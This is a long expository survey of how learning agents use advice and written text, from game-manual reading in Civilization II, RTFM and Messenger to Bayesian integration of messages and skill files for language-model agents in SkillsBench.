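### Reading advice or predicting it

The two main studies differ on how an agent should use what a teacher tells it. In the odd-one-out rooms, predicting explanations worked very well, while reading them as input didn't help. Agents that did both learned less well than agents that only predicted, perhaps because they could copy the words without learning anything about the objects. When Watkins and colleagues had agents predict advice, this worked slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning but was much less effective than having them read it. Predicting advice also didn't speed up learning in hard tasks such as the mazes for the four-legged robot.

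The most likely reason is that the teachers provided different information. "This is a red striped triangle" describes something the agent can already see, and "correct because it is uniquely striped" arrives after the choice. Reading either one gives the agent little help with the current decision, but having to predict them forces it to notice stripes. By contrast, an agent can act at once on a point along the route through a maze if it is told the point, but must already know the way to predict it.

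The studies also differed in whether the agent had to use what it read. Watkins and colleagues rewarded agents for following advice, while Lampinen and colleagues did not reward agents for using the explanations they read. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that agents can ignore inputs more easily than prediction targets. The experiments with cubes support this, since every reward model had access to the task description "pick up the larger cube", including the one that followed colour.

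Watkins and colleagues also used distillation to turn coached behaviour into a policy that needed no advice. The agents that read explanations had no such stage. This difference in later training may partly explain why reading failed in one study and succeeded in the other.

An agent can also do both, as in the crafting study, where one network predicted the instruction and the other used it to choose a move. Watkins and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, which worked about as well as distillation when the advice was a simple direction. With more complex advice, such as subgoals, the agent could not predict the advice well enough to succeed even in its training tasks. This fits the idea that prediction helps only when the agent can work out the advice from what it sees.

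Neither study varied the kind of information separately from how the agents used it. A direct test would put identical agents in the same rooms and give some of them descriptions, such as "this one is striped", and others directions, such as "go to the striped one". Half of each group would read the sentences and half would predict them. All the agents would then go through the same distillation before a test without words.

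## Reading about an environment whose rules are new

The unseen maps in the Frogger experiments kept the game's rules, so an agent that had learned to avoid cars could keep doing so. When the rules change, old behaviour can be wrong. Suppose a mage, a dog and a sword stand on a grid. One holds a message, one is the goal where the agent must deliver it, and one is an enemy. The agent loses if it touches the enemy or reaches the goal without the message. The roles change from game to game, but the starting picture can stay the same, so an agent that sees only the picture has to guess. If all six role assignments are equally likely, it will win about one game in six.

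The agent could discover the roles by losing a few times, but a zero-shot test doesn't allow this, so the information has to come from outside, for example from the sentence "the mage has the message". Training has to teach the agent how to use such sentences, because the behaviour that won one game may lose the next. Each new game comes with its own text, so the agent carries over its ability to read rather than earlier advice.

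These texts mostly describe the world instead of recommending moves, but they still count as advice here because they concern what to expect. It also matters whether a person or a program wrote them, because an agent can learn a program's few fixed sentence patterns and still be unable to use a manual that a person wrote. Luketina and colleagues noted in 2019 that most research on language in reinforcement learning used synthetic sentences, which a program generates from a simple grammar.

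### The manual for Civilization II

Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, used the official manual of *Civilization II*, which was written for human players. In this strategy game, players found cities, develop technologies and fight for control of the world. The manual's 2,083 sentences describe the game's rules and menus and give advice, such as to build cities on grassland with a river.

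A player in this game controls about 18 units on average, each with about 15 possible actions, which gives some 10²¹ combinations per turn. The program chooses among them by Monte-Carlo search. Before each real turn, it plays 500 simulated games from the current position, stops each after 20 steps, and compares its own score with the opponent's. It then takes the actions that led to the best average result. Since 500 games cover only a tiny part of the possibilities, the program also uses them to learn a Q-function, which estimates the value of actions it has rarely or never tried. The manual affects this estimate in four steps.

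1. For each action a that a unit could take in state s, the program picks one sentence from the manual. It picks sentence y with a probability proportional to e^(u·φ), where φ lists features that combine the sentence with the state and the action, and u holds their weights.
2. It labels each word in the sentence as describing an action, describing a state, or background.
3. It calculates Q = w·f, where the features f link the labelled words to the game. One feature, for example, is present when the action is to irrigate and the sentence contains "irrigate" as an action word.
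4. After each simulated game, it compares Q with the result and adjusts all the weights, including those that choose and label sentences.

The program learns which of the manual's sentences are useful without anyone labelling them. If it picks a sentence containing the word "irrigate", has settlers near a city irrigate the land, and the simulated games go well, it strengthens the link between the word and the action. It also becomes more likely to pick that sentence in similar positions. The program relearns all its weights from zero on every turn, so each time it must also relearn how the manual's words relate to the game. The manual's vocabulary partly matches the game's labels, which helps, but the program still won 49.0% of games without those matches.

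The main test counted wins within 100 steps against the game's built-in computer player, over 200 games per version.

| Version of the program | Games won within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Manual, with words labelled | 53.7% |
| Manual, without labels for the words | 46.7% |
| Manual with all its words shuffled | 40.3% |
| Similar network, no text | 26.1% |
| Simpler linear model, no text | 17.3% |

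The program with the manual won 65.4% of full-length games, and the best version without text won 31.5%. In a 2011 conference paper, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay had reported winning over 78%. They later found that a bug had made the game crash more often when the program was losing, which inflated every version's results.

As a control, the researchers moved the manual's words at random across the whole document, keeping the word frequencies and the network size the same. The win rate was 13 percentage points higher with the real manual than with the shuffled one, so the way the words formed sentences mattered. However, the win rate with the shuffled manual was 14 points higher than with no text. About half of the manual's apparent benefit therefore didn't depend on readable sentences, and may have come from the larger network or from single words that still matched something in the game.

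The researchers also mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to see which the program would pick. It picked sentences from the manual 71.8% of the time overall and 94.2% of the time in the first 25 steps, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The decline makes sense because the manual is for beginners and mostly covers the opening. A program that used the manual for only the first 50 steps won just as often as one that used it throughout. The mixed-text experiment did not measure how often a program with only newspaper articles would win.

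The study is good evidence that a program can get useful guidance from human-written text with no labels but the game's score. The study doesn't test new rules, because every game began from the same position under the same rules. The program could also try out any move in simulation before making it, so the manual mainly helped it decide where to search.

### Descriptions that connect two games

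Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017), in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved their agents to different games. They showed online workers videos of simple grid games and asked them to describe each object's behaviour. One worker wrote, "Red scorpion that moves up and down". Fewer than 3% of the sentences were instructions to the player. The researchers expected descriptions to transfer better than instructions, because an agent that has learned what "moves up and down" means can apply the phrase to a scorpion, a spider or a car.

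Their agent represents each object by two lists of numbers. One belongs to the object itself and starts out random. The other comes from the words of its description, so an unfamiliar object with a familiar description is not entirely new to the agent. The lists then enter a value iteration network, which imitates a standard planning calculation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s′) + γV(s′) ], where V(s) = max Q(s, a)

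T is the chance of reaching each next state s′, and R is the reward there. Each round of the calculation spreads the effect of a reward one step further, as each success does in Q-learning. The network never receives T or R, so it has to learn how descriptions relate to them from rewards, for example that a square near something that "chases the player" is a bad place to be.

The agents trained on one set of games, then continued to learn on another. In *Friends & Enemies*, which the researchers designed, the player must meet friendly figures and avoid hostile ones. In *Freeway* the player must cross a road, and in *Bomberman* and *Boulderchase* the player must find an exit among enemies. The table compares the planning network with and without descriptions. Early reward is the average reward over the first 50,000 steps in the new game.

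| Training game → new game | Early reward, no text | Early reward, text | Final reward, no text | Final reward, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends & Enemies → a faster version | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Friends & Enemies → Freeway | −0.32 | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bomberman → Boulderchase | 3.77 | 5.37 | 12.22 | 12.08 |

Descriptions improved the agents' early performance but made almost no difference to their final performance. Even with descriptions, the agents fell some way short of succeeding on their first attempt. In *Freeway*, where the highest possible reward is 1, they earned almost no reward early on. One reason may be that the descriptions of the two games shared only 18% of their vocabulary, so the agents had to learn the new words from scratch.

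The benefit depended on the learning algorithm. When the researchers added the same descriptions to an ordinary deep Q-network, which has no planning component, early reward rose slightly in two of the transfers and fell from 3.77 to 3.44 in *Boulderchase*. Descriptions also added little when an agent could practise on all the games it would play. Planning networks that trained on 20 versions of *Friends & Enemies* together averaged 1.37 with descriptions and 1.35 without them.

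In a small demonstration, Narasimhan and colleagues placed an unfamiliar figure on an otherwise empty grid. A trained network gave the squares around the figure higher values if its description was friendly and lower values if it was hostile, before the agent had encountered the figure. This is direct evidence that the words affected the agent's expectations. But the main experiments had no control with mismatched descriptions. The researchers also matched every description to its figure in advance, so the agents didn't have to work out which figure a sentence was about.

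### Read to Fight Monsters

The game in Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*, whose name stands for "Read to Fight Monsters", changes its rules in every episode. In one episode, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The agent also receives a document, which includes these facts among others that don't matter:

- The goblin, the jaguar and the lynx belong to the Order of the Forest.
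- Fanatical and shimmering weapons beat fire monsters.
- Arcane and blessed weapons beat poison monsters.

Suppose the grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer, and the agent can hold only one weapon. The agent has to work out that the goblin is the target and that fanatical weapons beat fire monsters. It should then fetch the sword, avoid the bat and attack the goblin. In the next episode, the goblin may belong to the Rebel Enclave and fanatical weapons may beat cold monsters, so remembering that the sword beat the goblin would not help.

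Their network, txt2π, reads the document several times, and its results so far affect which words it gives the most weight next. It first turns the goal into a list of numbers, c. Each word i in the document has its own list, hᵢ, and the network gives that word a weight proportional to e^(c·hᵢ). In a three-word document where the values of c·hᵢ are 3, 1 and 0, the weights are 84%, 11% and 4%. The weighted average of the words' lists is a summary of the document, in which the sentence about the Order of the Forest should dominate.

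The network then uses the summary to change how it processes the grid. It replaces each visual feature x with (1 + g)x + b, where g and b depend on the text. If a feature responds to goblins, a large g strengthens that response. In the same way, the network uses the grid to change how it processes the text. After it picks out a fire goblin, it can go back to the document and give more weight to the sentence about fire. After five such layers, the network chooses a move.

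Zhong and colleagues split the games so that no combination of monster, team, weapon type and element appeared in both training and test. The words in the test games were all familiar, but the agents had no further training on the new combinations.

| Version of the game | Wins, training rules | Wins, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest, 6 × 6 grid | 84% | 83% |
| Simplest, trained on 6 × 6 and tested on 10 × 10 | | 66% |
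| Full, 6 × 6 grid | 65% | 55% |
| Full, trained on 6 × 6 and tested on 10 × 10 | | 55% |
| Full, 10 × 10 grid | 61% | 43% |

With two monsters and two weapons, an agent that picked both at random would win a quarter of the time. An ordinary convolutional network with access to the same text won 25% of the simplest games with new rules, so it apparently learned nothing from reading. Versions of txt2π with one component missing won about 49%. They often attacked the right monster with a random weapon, so they had used the goal but not the facts about weapons. The complete network won 83%, which required using both the goal and the facts about weapons.

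Scores fell to between 43% and 55% in the full game, where the monsters hunt the player, each team has several members, and the document consists of varied sentences. An agent would score about the same in the simple game by choosing its weapon at random, although the weaker agents in the full game also lost by running from monsters until time ran out. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 27 points. Human players could win consistently. The network couldn't learn the full game directly, reaching only 23% even in training, so the researchers began with the simplest version and added one difficulty at a time.

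A program generated the text by filling names into templates that people had written, 12 for the goal and 10 for each of the two kinds of fact. This can produce billions of different documents, but a goblin is always called "goblin". The grid used the same words as the document, so the agent could match them without learning what they referred to.

### Messenger and human-written descriptions

This section's opening example, with its mage, dog and sword, is a simplified game of Messenger. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) designed Messenger to remove this shortcut, and describe it in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent sees symbols that have no connection with the words in the manual. Online workers wrote 5,316 descriptions, in which an aeroplane might be a "jet", a "flying machine" or, because of a typing error, a "plan".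 The agent has to learn from rewards alone which symbol each of these names refers to.

One game at the hardest level has two thieves, two mages and a dog. According to its manual, a crook with "top-secret paperwork" is approaching, and a mugger who is rushing away is dangerous. A fleeing wizard has the goal, while a mage who can't move and a motionless mongrel are enemies. The manual also mentions a fleeing dog that has the goal, but the game has no such dog. The agent has to recognize that "crook" and "mugger" refer to figures that look the same, watch which one is coming closer, and take the message from that one. It must then bring the message to the mage that moves.

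The researchers' network, EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention), builds a description of each figure from the manual. BERT first turns the words into numbers. For each sentence i, the network then calculates a key kᵢ, which should reflect who the sentence is about, and a value vᵢ, which should reflect that figure's role. Each symbol on the grid has a query q. The network represents the figure as

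x = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^(q·kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists, 256 in this case. If the products q·kᵢ for three sentences are 64, 16 and 16, dividing by 16 gives 4, 1 and 1, and the weights are about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The figure's representation is then almost entirely the role in the first sentence. The part of the network that chooses moves works with these representations, so it can learn once how to deal with an enemy and apply this to any figure that the manual describes as one.

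The networks trained on 44 games and were tested on 32. No figure carried the message in both training and test games, and no figure was the goal in both. The test descriptions were also new. In stage 1, three figures stand still, two steps from the agent, which only has to touch the right one. In stage 2 the figures can move, and in stage 3 there are five, including lookalikes. The table gives the share of test games each network won.

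| Network | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Same, but told which figure each sentence describes | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| Matches words to figures by how often they occur together | 66% | 41% | 3% |
| txt2π, adapted from RTFM | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Average of all the descriptions | 7% | 5% | |
| Roles as a list of symbols, no text | 18% | 5% | |

The txt2π results show how memorised behaviour fails here. The network won 94% of its stage 2 training games but almost none of the test games, although it had the manual in both. Touching a figure at random would succeed a third of the time in stage 1, so a 2.5% win rate is far worse than guessing. This happens because the split ensures that a figure that was always the goal in training is never the goal in the test, so an agent that relies on memorised roles will go to the wrong figure.

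EMMA also learned words that it could not have learned by counting how often words and symbols occurred together. In some training games the mage, the sword and the orb always appeared together, so the word "mage" occurred equally often with all three symbols. The agent could identify the mage only by touching one of them and comparing the result with the manual. EMMA won these training games as often as the others in stage 2, while the network that relied on counts won 22% of these and 85% of the others.

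EMMA's use of the text had limits even in stage 2. When the researchers replaced familiar names with synonyms absent from training, it still won 75% of games. But when they deleted one of the three descriptions, it won only 33%, although two of the roles are enough to deduce the third. After training with sentences such as "the mage is not the message", which require the same deduction, EMMA averaged 59% in the stage 2 test, and its results varied widely between runs.

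EMMA's failure on stage 3 was mainly a failure to learn, since it won only 22% of the training games. The version given the figure each sentence described won 80% of the test games, so the difficulty was telling apart two identical mages by their movement, not understanding the roles. EMMA receives only the three latest frames, and the figures move at half the agent's speed, so those frames show about one step of movement. Expert human players won 84% of stage 3 games, though they saw abbreviated names on the grid and didn't have to learn what the symbols meant.

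These results support the claim that text can help where experience can't, since training can't reveal the roles in a new game. As in the odd-one-out rooms, though, labels attached to the figures would probably have worked about as well as English. The network without text failed even though it received the true roles as symbols, but those symbols came in one list, separate from the figures on the grid. Sentences have the advantage that people can write them without knowing how the agent represents the game, and EMMA learned to use such sentences.

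More recent research has tried to teach agents about movement more directly. EMMA had to learn what "fleeing" means from rewards, although every frame shows which figures have moved away. A world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next in an environment, can also learn from these changes if it predicts the next frame from the manual. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) applies this idea to Messenger and a related benchmark, Messenger-WM, in which the agent can learn what names, roles and types of movement mean from both rewards and transitions.

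### Agents that ask questions

A manual has to exist before the agent enters the environment, and most of it may be irrelevant. In *Ask Before You Act*, Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues (2022) instead let the agent question an "oracle", a program with full information about the environment. Before each move, the agent produces a statement such as "green goal is north" or "red door is closed". The oracle replies that the statement is true, that it is false, that no single object fits it, or that it is ungrammatical. The statements are synthetic language generated from a small grammar, so the agent never has to interpret a person's words.

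The agents learned in two small rooms with a door between them, then moved to four larger rooms, where they continued to learn. In the first rooms, they earned a small bonus for asking about an object that existed and lost the same amount for an ungrammatical question. In the new rooms, only the penalty applied. The comparison agent had the same networks for vision and memory but couldn't ask questions. The highest possible reward is close to 1.

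| Agent | Average reward in the new rooms |
|---|---|
| Asks questions, true answers | 0.711 |
| Asks questions, random answers | 0.565 |
| Can't ask questions | 0.202 |

True answers helped, but about 70% of the gain over the agent without questions remained when the answers were random. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, such as the additional network or the different training. The averages cover seven runs, and their standard deviations, from 0.135 to 0.239, are large enough to make the difference between true and random answers uncertain.

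The agent's questions were not very inquisitive either. Most were about the green goal, probably because every environment has one, so the question was always safe. Sometimes the agent learned that the goal was to the south and turned south, but at other times its next move had no visible connection to the answer. Asking about the goal makes sense when the agent can't see it, and the oracle's reply gave it information that the comparison agent never received in any form. But only the number and size of the rooms were new. Doors and goals worked as they had in training, so the agent never had to ask what an unfamiliar object did, as it would have to if the rules changed.

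## Combining advice with the learner's own experience

The agents that learned to read game manuals needed long training before they could use a sentence, and their manuals were accurate. A person can read one short note about an unfamiliar game, act on it immediately, and drop part of it after a few moves. Colas and colleagues built a model that does something similar by treating a message and its own experience as two kinds of evidence about the game's rules.

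The model and people played the same ten games. In each game, the player moves a dark blue square among squares of other colours, with no on-screen explanation of what those colours do. Yellow might kill the player, green might be the goal, and pushing one colour into another might create something useful.

### Weighing a message against experience

The model keeps 20 candidate sets of rules at a time. Each set, called a theory, is a short program that states how every kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds collide, and how the player wins or loses. The model scores each theory T using its experience E and the message L:

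P(T | E, L) ∝ P(T) · P(E | T) · P(L | T)

P(T) is higher for simple games, since it gives any two kinds of object a one in four chance of affecting each other. To estimate P(E | T), the model goes back to the moment before each event, such as a square disappearing, and replays its move 20 times under the candidate rules. If the event happens in 15 of the 20 replays, its probability is 0.75. For P(L | T), a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, receives a description of the candidate rules and is asked to advise a new player. The program then calculates the probability that the language model would write exactly the message the agent received. This probability is tiny for any message, but only the ratio between theories matters.

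Suppose a message warns that yellow squares kill, and there are only two theories, that they kill or that they are harmless. The table uses invented numbers.

| Evidence | Probability if yellow kills | Probability if yellow is harmless | Chance that yellow kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (prior) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The message | 0.03 | 0.001 | 88% |
| The agent touches yellow and survives | 0.05 | 1 | 27% |
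| It touches yellow again and survives | 0.05 | 1 | 2% |

After the message, the two products are 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 and 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, and 0.006 is 88% of their sum. Two harmless contacts are then enough to overturn the warning. Harrison and colleagues used temperature schedules to set in advance how quickly the advice should fade, but this calculation doesn't require one.

The calculation assumes the writer knew the true rules, and the model has no separate term for mistakes. Suppose the model allowed a 10% chance that the writer had the rule backwards. The message's probability would then be 0.0271 if yellow kills and 0.0039 if it is harmless, and the message would raise the chance that yellow kills to only 63%.

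A game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible theories, so the model can't score them all. It changes one rule at a time and always keeps a change that improves the score. If a change lowers the score, the model keeps it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. The language model also guides this search by answering multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens when the player touches yellow. Its answers affect how likely the model is to try each change.

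### One message from an earlier player

The experiment had 120 people in three groups of 40. Each person played five of the ten games, with 15 lives per game to complete its four levels. The first group had no help, the second saw messages written by people in the first, and the third saw messages written by the model. The researchers told readers that the messages might contain mistakes, and paid writers a bonus if their readers did well. The model played each game 20 times under each of these three conditions.

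The learning score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a player completes more levels in fewer lives.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Median attempts needed, no message | 4 | 2.5 |
| Median attempts needed, message from a person | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Gain in learning score, message from a person | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Gain in learning score, message from the model | 0.15 | 0.088 |

The gains matched the content of the messages. In four of the games, players who had read a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. In *Relational*, where players must combine objects to create useful ones, people and models that had read about combining objects discovered the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. The small gains in games of motor skill, mentioned earlier, also fit this pattern. No group received a message about the wrong game, which would have tested whether reading any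 message makes players more careful or motivated, but such a general effect would not easily explain these specific gains.

However, a writer had up to 15 lives to learn the game, so a reader who needed only two or three attempts was drawing on far more experience than their own. The comparison shows that a message saves the reader time, but not that it is more useful than the experience it was based on.

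The model also had a lot of built-in knowledge. The games are programs in Video Game Description Language, which has a fixed list of object types and collision effects. The model's theories use the same language, so it could in principle find the true rules of every game. It also received the colour and position of each object instead of an image. With these advantages, it solved all ten games without advice within ten lives, so messages could improve its performance less.

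People also did some of the grounding by hand, since the instructions for the multiple-choice questions explain how to turn common phrases into rules. For example, if a message tells the player to protect objects of some colour, the language model must answer that the player loses when all those objects die. Without the questions, the gain from messages fell from 0.088 to 0.030, apparently in the tests with messages written by the model. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the message to suggest rules rather than to score them.

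Colas and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary reinforcement learner could use the messages. It would need thousands of examples to connect words with actions, but each message described one game to one player.

The model learned more from its own messages than from people's, even when it wrote its messages after observing people's games. The researchers attributed the difference to the style of the messages. People included comparisons, such as "orange is like terminator", and general strategies that the model's rules can't express. But a single language model, with the same instructions, both wrote the model's messages and judged how well each theory explained them, so it was unusually well suited to reading them. For people, the difference between the two kinds of message was small and could have been due to chance.

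### False warnings and missing information

Some mistakes in people's messages were easy to discover. One writer told players of *Relational* to push blue squares into orange ones, when the right colour was yellow. A player who follows this advice soon sees that it doesn't work. The false warning about green blocks, described earlier, was harder to correct because the person and the model that received it avoided the blocks for three episodes.

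The model's way of exploring may explain why it did so. It values an experiment by how much its 20 theories disagree about the result:

exploration value = 1 − (number of theories giving the most common prediction) / 20

If 15 theories predict that green kills and five predict that it is harmless, testing green has a value of 0.25. If a convincing message brings all 20 into agreement, the value is 0. Even when some theories disagree, the model plans using only the best one. A plan is penalized 100 points if that theory predicts it will lose the game, while progress towards the chosen experiment earns at most 1. The model might therefore never make the two harmless contacts that overturned the warning in the example above.

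This case involved only one person and one model. The measure was how often they touched the blocks, not how much the mistake affected their results. The player wins *Avoid George* by keeping at least one green block from turning purple until time runs out, which doesn't require touching the green blocks.

False advice can also persist when people get evidence against it. In *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, 103 people learned by trial and error which symbol in each of three pairs brought more reward. The researchers had first told them, falsely, that one of the poorer symbols had the best chance of being correct. In the model that best fitted their choices, people learn the symbols' values normally but add a fixed bonus to the recommended symbol when choosing. If the bonus is 0.2, a person will keep favouring that symbol until the alternative seems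 more than 0.2 better. *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* instead found that a bonus added to the outcome explained its results, so that even a loss felt better if it came from following advice. In both models the bonus stays the same however much evidence a person collects, whereas in Colas and colleagues' model each new observation can weaken the message's influence.

True advice can also limit exploration if it is incomplete. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschool children a toy with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. In one condition, an adult said she would show the child how the toy worked, then made it squeak. In the other three, she was interrupted just after the same demonstration, made the toy squeak as if by accident, or showed no function.

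| What the adult did | Different actions children tried | Other functions they found, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeaker | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then had to leave | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Found it "by accident" | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a reasonable inference from what the teacher left out. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy also has a light, and that a teacher who knew about the light would leave it out 10% of the time. After a lesson about the squeaker alone, the child's estimate falls to 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 9%. An accidental squeak is equally likely with or without a light, so it leaves the estimate at 50%.

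The teaching in this experiment combined words with a demonstration, so the results can't show whether words alone would have had the same effect. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* later found that instruction narrowed children's exploration only when it came with a demonstration of the function.

Missing information might mislead the model of Colas and colleagues in the same way. Its instructions for writing advice require a list of every interaction in which one object kills or transforms another. A message that omits an interaction should therefore be less likely under a theory that includes it, and the model may wrongly reject that theory. This could be partly why the model learned poorly from people's messages in *Plaque Attack*, where writers often left out important mechanics they had discovered.

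### Messages passed along a chain

The writers in the main experiment had usually learned a lot about a game before describing it. To test whether partial knowledge could accumulate, Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten models, in which each model had only two lives and then wrote a message for the next. In the eight games that the first generation had not already mastered, later generations scored between 0.44 and 0.57 higher than the first on the learning score, and some chains came close to mastery by the second generation.

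Two games had setbacks. In *Relational*, one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so a model that knows the rules can still use up both lives. In *Plaque Attack*, the player can either shoot the attackers or win back damaged bases. A message usually described only one strategy, which sometimes kept later models from trying the other.

*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier, similar experiment with 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten games with two lives per game. First-generation players completed almost 20 levels in all, and the number rose by about 1.5 with each generation. Later generations also needed fewer key presses to finish a level.

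Each player in these chains began with the previous player's message already in the text box and could edit it, add to it or leave it alone. If someone played badly, the useful advice often survived, and the next player could master the game. The models lacked this safeguard. Each wrote a new message from its own best theory, so any fact missing from that theory was lost to the rest of the chain.

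The messages grew from a median of two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. Concrete statements about how objects behave were associated with improvements in the next player's results similar to those associated with concrete statements about what to do. Descriptions therefore had no clear advantage over instructions here, although the simulated mushroom pickers described earlier gained more from descriptions when they had many choices to make. However, the players chose what to write, so the association doesn't prove that either kind of statement caused the improvement.

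Tessler and colleagues also compared the chains with people who had learned the same games alone, with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average individual after roughly the same number of lives. This is a stricter test than comparing readers with unaided beginners because it counts all the experience that went into the messages. The messages let a new player continue about where the last one had stopped, but they were no better than an equal amount of direct experience. The comparison was slightly unfair to the chains because each new player had to restart from the first level. The people who played alone also came from a separate study, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

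### Reading compared with watching

Neither study included players who watched someone else play instead of reading a message. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge might have accumulated without language, and suggest testing replays of the game.

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues compared reading and watching with playing unaided in the game *Frostbite*. Each group had about 70 first-time players. In their first game, those who knew only the controls averaged 356 points, those who had read the original manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched an 86-second video of a competent player averaged 1,144. Both aided groups clearly outscored the unaided group. The researchers did not test the manual against the video, but a rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.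 The manual was also a more reliable source than a message from another player, and its readers had to answer questions about the rules before they played.

In the 2020 game by Sumers and colleagues, chat and demonstration also led to similar scores when the teacher could see what the learner saw. So a replay would quite possibly have helped the players in Colas and colleagues' study as much as a message did.

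The value of a replay would depend on what the other player was trying to do. Ying, Truong and colleagues studied this in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), using a game where people had to reach a treasure chest, sometimes behind a coloured barrier. They needed an amulet to pass the barrier, and only one of several wizards had it. At each step, they could move or watch another player, who usually knew the right wizard but might want a different chest. People watched longer when the other player's first moves left it unclear where that player was going. They hardly watched at all when they themselves started close enough to the wizards to check. A sentence telling them which wizard had the amulet would have given them the same information without the wait, if it was true.

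## Advice for agents built on language models

Most of the agents described so far started out knowing no language. Designers had to define "near" for them by hand, or the agents had to play thousands of games to learn which symbol was the mage. A large language model starts with most of this grounding because it has already learned from text what such words usually mean. The main questions for these models are whether advice changes their behavior, whether the change is an improvement, and how long it lasts.

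*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* sorts methods by where the advice is kept. A comment in a model's prompt, such as "try dividing by 2, not 4", affects the current attempt but doesn't change the model itself. If the agent saves the comment in a file or memory, it can reread it during later tasks. Training can also use the comment to adjust the model's weights, and the model may then act on it without seeing the text. Wrong advice is harder to remove from the weights than from a file, where it is easy to find and delete.

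### Comments that models ignore

A model can understand a comment and still not act on it. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a teacher pointed out the step where Gemini 2.5 Flash had probably gone wrong in solving a differential equation. The model said it would stick with its answer and repeated it. After a second, more detailed correction, it gave the same answer again without any reasoning.

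Practice on mathematics with a teacher's comments also helped models use comments on other subjects. The teacher can be a copy of the student because it sees the correct solution. The student earns a reward if it reaches the right answer within a set number of turns. After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 56% of a set of linguistic puzzles with a teacher's help, up from 42%. In competitive programming, its score rose from 33% to 37%. Ordinary training on single attempts at mathematics problems left both scores almost unchanged, so the gains seem to come from practice with comments. The teacher wrote new comments for each task, so the model carried over a skill rather than any particular advice.

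The teachers' comments were based on correct solutions, so the students had little practice rejecting bad advice. Klissarov and colleagues say such training might encourage sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the user says.

### Skill files written by people and by agents

Many people now keep their advice to agents in folders called skills. Each skill contains written instructions for one kind of task and sometimes programs, templates or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks with automatic pass-or-fail checks. Contributors had to provide expertise for a whole class of problems, and the researchers rejected skills that gave away the answer to a particular task. They ran 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that gives a model access to files and tools) on every task, three times with the skills and three times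 without.

Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. One task was to use river data to identify places at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill tried their own methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to fit it, which raised the pass rate to 68.5%. On average, skills helped most in natural science, by 28.8 percentage points, and least in mathematics, by 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that models gain less in fields that their training already covers well.

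A few skills made agents perform worse. In an exam-scheduling task, agents followed a general recipe instead of the better strategy they would otherwise have used, and the pass rate fell by 7.4 points. The researchers recommend specifying in each skill where it applies.

On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Curated skills from people |
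|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none, but bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. Claude Code wrote its skills and solved the tasks in a single session, and in one task it used up the session writing skills before it had produced an answer. The results therefore reflect this way of producing and delivering skills more than the quality of the advice in them.

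Some of the advice was wrong. In a task that asked for the mass of a scanned object, the agent's self-written skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres, and following it made the answer wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption, although the test's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success for a self-written skill came from an agent that had listed the items the test would check, so the skill was closer to an answer key than to advice.

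A larger test in finance found that self-written skills had almost no effect. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports average scores of 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones, based on 5,280 evaluations per condition. The curated skills raised scores by 0.278 in portfolio construction and 0.218 in risk management, where they included tested programs for the calculations. In fundamental analysis, the gain was only 0.054. Much of the benefit of skills may therefore come from tools rather than advice. SkillsBench doesn't separate the two either, and some of its most helpful skills included ready-made programs.

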